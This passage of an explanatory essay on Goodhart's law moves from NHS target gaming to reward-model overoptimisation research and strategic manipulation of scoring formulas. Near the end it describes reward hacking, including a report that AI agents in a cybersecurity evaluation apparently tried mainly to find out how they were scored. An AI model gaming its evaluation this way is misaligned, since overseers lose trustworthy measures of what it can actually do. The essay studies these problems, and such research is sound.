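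Other NHS targets worked less well. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) collected evidence of gaming, most of which was found by chance because nobody audited the figures systematically. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found evidence in a third of ambulance trusts that staff had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. The altered records could show a spike of calls at eight minutes instead of the gradual decline expected in accurate records.

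Accident and emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours. Some left patients queuing outside in ambulances until they were confident of meeting the limit. Officially, 96% of patients spent less than four hours there in 2004/05, but only 77% of surveyed patients reported this. The survey figure had been 69% two years earlier, so the official number probably exaggerated a real improvement.

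In the worst case in their collection, a large hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. The waiting times for new patients may still have been accurate, since they did not include the patients who were harmed.

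## How AI alignment researchers quote and test the sentence

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems do what people want. Researchers in the field quote both wordings of the law and disagree about who wrote the famous one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang open with the famous sentence and credit it to Strathern. Majka and El-Mhamdi credit Hoskin with the rewording and Strathern with popularizing it, and write of "Goodhart-Strathern" cases. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, first quotes the sentence as an anonymous "adage" and later credits the law's "modern formulation" to Hoskin, without citing Strathern.

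Others attribute her words to Goodhart. *Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024) prints them above the signature "Charles Goodhart". The paper is about reward models, which score an AI system's answers as a stand-in for human judgement, and it uses the law to warn that even a good reward model has its limits. OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* makes a similar point about proxies in general, and gives the sentence's origin only as economics. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) quotes both wordings, cites only Goodhart, and treats Strathern's as a simpler way of putting his.

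*Embedded Agency* quotes Goodhart's 1975 text, but uses "Goodhart's law" to mean that optimisation magnifies small differences between what people ask for and what they want. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (autumn 2026), Landgrebe and Smith credit Strathern with generalising Goodhart's point, and use it to argue that AI test scores prove little. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (autumn 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias quote neither Goodhart nor Strathern, but call overoptimisation an extreme form of the law. Overoptimisation means pushing a proxy so far that the goal stops improving or gets worse.

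Most of these papers, whichever wording they quote, use it to make the stronger claim that pursuing a proxy eventually damages the goal. Alignment researchers can test that claim experimentally thousands of times, which nobody could do with the British money supply.

### From human judgements to a score

Developers would like to train a language model on the quality of its answers, but paying people to judge millions of answers would cost too much. The usual way round this has four steps:

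1. Developers take a language model and train it further on good answers that people have written.
2. The model writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, and people choose the better answer in each pair.
3. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices. If it gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, it is predicting that people will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means 88%.
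4. Developers optimise the language model against the scores. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the model itself so that it writes high-scoring answers more often.

Researchers measure the amount of optimisation by how far it moves the model from its starting point. Their usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

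KL = average of ln(p(y) / p₀(y))

Here p₀(y) is the starting model's probability of writing the answer y, p(y) is the optimised model's probability, and the average is over the optimised model's answers. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 answers and 10 nats for the best of 60,000.

### The gold-model experiment

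To find out when optimisation stops helping, researchers need to know how good the optimised answers really are, which again takes many human judgements. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of those labels and served as the proxies. The researchers optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

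As optimisation increased, the gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Two formulas fit the gold score well:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the average gold score, with the starting model's score set to zero, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α is how fast the gold score would rise if the proxy stayed accurate, and β is how fast the proxy becomes less accurate.

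The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero and R = α²/4β. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which means keeping the best of about 1,400 answers. At d = 5 the gold score would be back where it started, but best-of-n sampling is too weak a form of optimisation to get that far, since it would need about 200 billion answers to every question.

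Reinforcement learning can go much further. Its curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. In the tasks OpenAI had studied by 2022, such as summarising text, the true objective typically began to fall at around 10 nats. If the formula held that far out, the gains would be gone by about 74 nats.

The best-of-n formula also predicted new results well. The researchers chose it after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000.

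Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked higher. More training data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A common safeguard, which penalises the model during training for moving away from its starting point, did no better than stopping earlier.

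The smooth curves are averages over many questions, and results for single questions are less regular. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, its top answer was a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, its top answer was about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

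The gold model is also a fallible measure. The experiment shows how far a small reward model can drift from a large one, but leaves out any gap between the large one and what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, and mention an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. Both gaps matter in real training, so the results could start to move away from what people want before the gold score falls.

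### Later experiments

Overoptimisation also occurs in some newer methods that train the language model directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements of the answers in place of a gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for the length of answers, which such training tends to exaggerate, didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

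Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, and asked how much further a proxy can be optimised if it is trained on more data. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold score grew very slowly, roughly in line with √(ln M). Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) by only 40%, and doubling it from its value at 600 would take about 130 billion comparisons. Their rule of thumb is that ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more nats of optimisation.

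The evidence for slow growth is better than the evidence for the exact formula. With their smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, only slightly more than the 99.0% explained by ln M. Their theory also treats the quality of answers as independent draws from a bell curve. It gives an upper limit on the gains but doesn't explain why the gold score then falls.

Karwowski and colleagues do explain a fall, though in much simpler settings than language. They simulated agents in small artificial worlds, such as grids that an agent crosses to reach a corner. They gave each world a true reward and a series of proxies for it, then trained agents on the proxies with increasing pressure. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. That percentage depends on which worlds and proxies they chose, so it is a poor guide to how often the problem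 occurs in real systems. But the experiments do show that an imperfect proxy often causes no such fall, even under heavy pressure.

Their explanation is geometric. Suppose someone wants to get as far north as possible but earns money for moving north-east. At first, walking north-east achieves both. Then the walker meets a fence that runs east and slightly south. Following the fence still earns money, but each step now takes the walker further south. In the simulations, the limits on what an agent can do act as the fences, and the more a proxy's direction differs from the goal's, the more likely it is to lead the agent the wrong way along one.

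Karwowski and colleagues derive an early-stopping rule that provably avoids the fall in true reward, and they bound how much true reward the rule may sacrifice. Some sacrifice is unavoidable because a rule that stops for safety will sometimes stop when further optimization would have increased the true reward.

### When someone reacts to the score

Goodhart himself applied his law to machine learning in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which quotes the 1975 wording and studies a prediction formula that people try to game. For example, a lender might estimate a formula from old records that nobody had a reason to falsify, then publish it and use it to score new applicants.

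Suppose the formula adds β points for each unit of some quantity x, and inflating x by an amount a is a burden to an applicant equivalent to losing (c/2)a² points. Each applicant inflates x until the added burden of a little more would equal the added gain, which happens at a = β/c. The prediction is then β²/c too high, an error that Hennessy and Goodhart call "Goodhart bias". If β is 2 and c is 4, every applicant inflates x by half a unit, which gains one point and carries a burden of half a point.

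Their remedy is to anticipate the gaming. The lender takes a candidate formula, works out how applicants would respond to it, adds that response to the old records, and chooses the formula that predicts best on the altered records. In the example, the lender subtracts one point from everybody. If the cost of inflating x depends on the percentage increase, people with more of x inflate it by more, so the lender should instead lower β from 2 to about 1.46. Applicants still have to cheat, because an honest one would lose a point, so they all bear the cost even though the lender is no longer fooled.

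The remedy works this well because the lender knows what manipulation costs and everyone faces the same costs. Hennessy and Goodhart cite other work in which people differ and some bias always remains. The example also shows how the two statements of the law differ. When every score is one point too high, the old formula gives wrong predictions, as Goodhart would expect. But the scores still rank applicants just as well, so in Strathern's sense the measure is as good as it was before.

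As a similar remedy, AI developers can collect new human judgements of the optimised model's answers and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would raise the gold score by βd ln k. At the distance where the score previously peaked, four rounds would more than double it. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and because the formula is least reliable at short distances, where it overstates how steeply the score rises.

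The language model in those experiments had no information that a score existed. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. Reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well in a way its designers did not intend, can involve such deliberate manipulation. In August 2026 the evaluation group METR found that AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to find out how it was scored. Such agents are more like Strathern's students than the models in the 2022 experiments were.

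Benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare AI models, are targets because companies try to score well on them. Landgrebe and Smith describe how OpenAI stopped reporting results on the programming test SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Only the memorisation resembles Goodhart's law, and it may be an accident of training on public web pages. The flaws were there before anyone aimed at the test, and some made models look worse than they were by rejecting correct solutions. A clearer case is Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, where some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith use these failures to defend their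 view that human-level AI is mathematically impossible, but flaws in a test are not evidence that models lack the ability it was meant to measure.

### How well the sentence fits

Strathern's "becomes" barely applies to reward models. Exam classes and the money supply existed before people aimed at them, but developers build a reward model in order to optimise against it. Hoskin's objection that targets were built into measures from the start is therefore truer of reward models than of exams. The closest equivalent to "becoming" a target is the shift, during optimisation, from answers like those in the reward model's training data to unusual ones that happen to score well. Gao and colleagues think this shift is the main reason the gold score falls.

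A score can become a worse measure without anyone gaming it. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes the same answers it would have written anyway, and a program picks the one with the highest score. Goodhart's older wording, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" under pressure, fits this case better than Strathern's, because a reward model is a regularity learned from past choices. Even "will tend to collapse" seems strong for a fall in 19.3% of cases.

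The sentence also doesn't indicate how much pressure is too much, which is what a developer most needs to know. OpenAI found that optimising the proxy served the goal up to about ten nats, which is as much selection as keeping the best of 60,000 answers. Liu and colleagues had people compare answers from models trained on different reward models with the preferred answers in a standard dataset. The model trained on the best reward model won 80% of the comparisons and lost 2%. A developer who took "ceases to be a good measure" literally would have missed those gains.

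Strathern's sentence is still useful as an easily remembered warning. Outside an experiment there is no gold model, and the proxy score keeps climbing after the goal has begun to fall, so a developer who watches only that score can't tell when the goal has peaked. Liu and colleagues found something similar when they compared reward models. The one that gave the highest scores during training produced the worst final model, and the one that gave the lowest produced the best. Different reward models use different scales, so this isn't proof of overoptimisation, but it is a good reason to judge a trained model by something other than the score it was trained on.
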